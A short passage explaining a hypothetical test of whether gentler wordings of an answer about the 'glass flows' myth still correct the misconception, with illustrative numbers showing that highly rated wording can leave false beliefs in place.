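A separate check could catch wording so gentle that it hides the truth. The developer would show each version to people who believe that glass flows and then ask them whether it does. Suppose 90 out of 100 people gave up the belief after reading the blunt answer, 88 after the gentle one, and 60 after the one that only described uneven sheets. The gentle answer would be a good replacement for the blunt one, but the third would leave 40 people still believing that glass flows, however highly they rated it.
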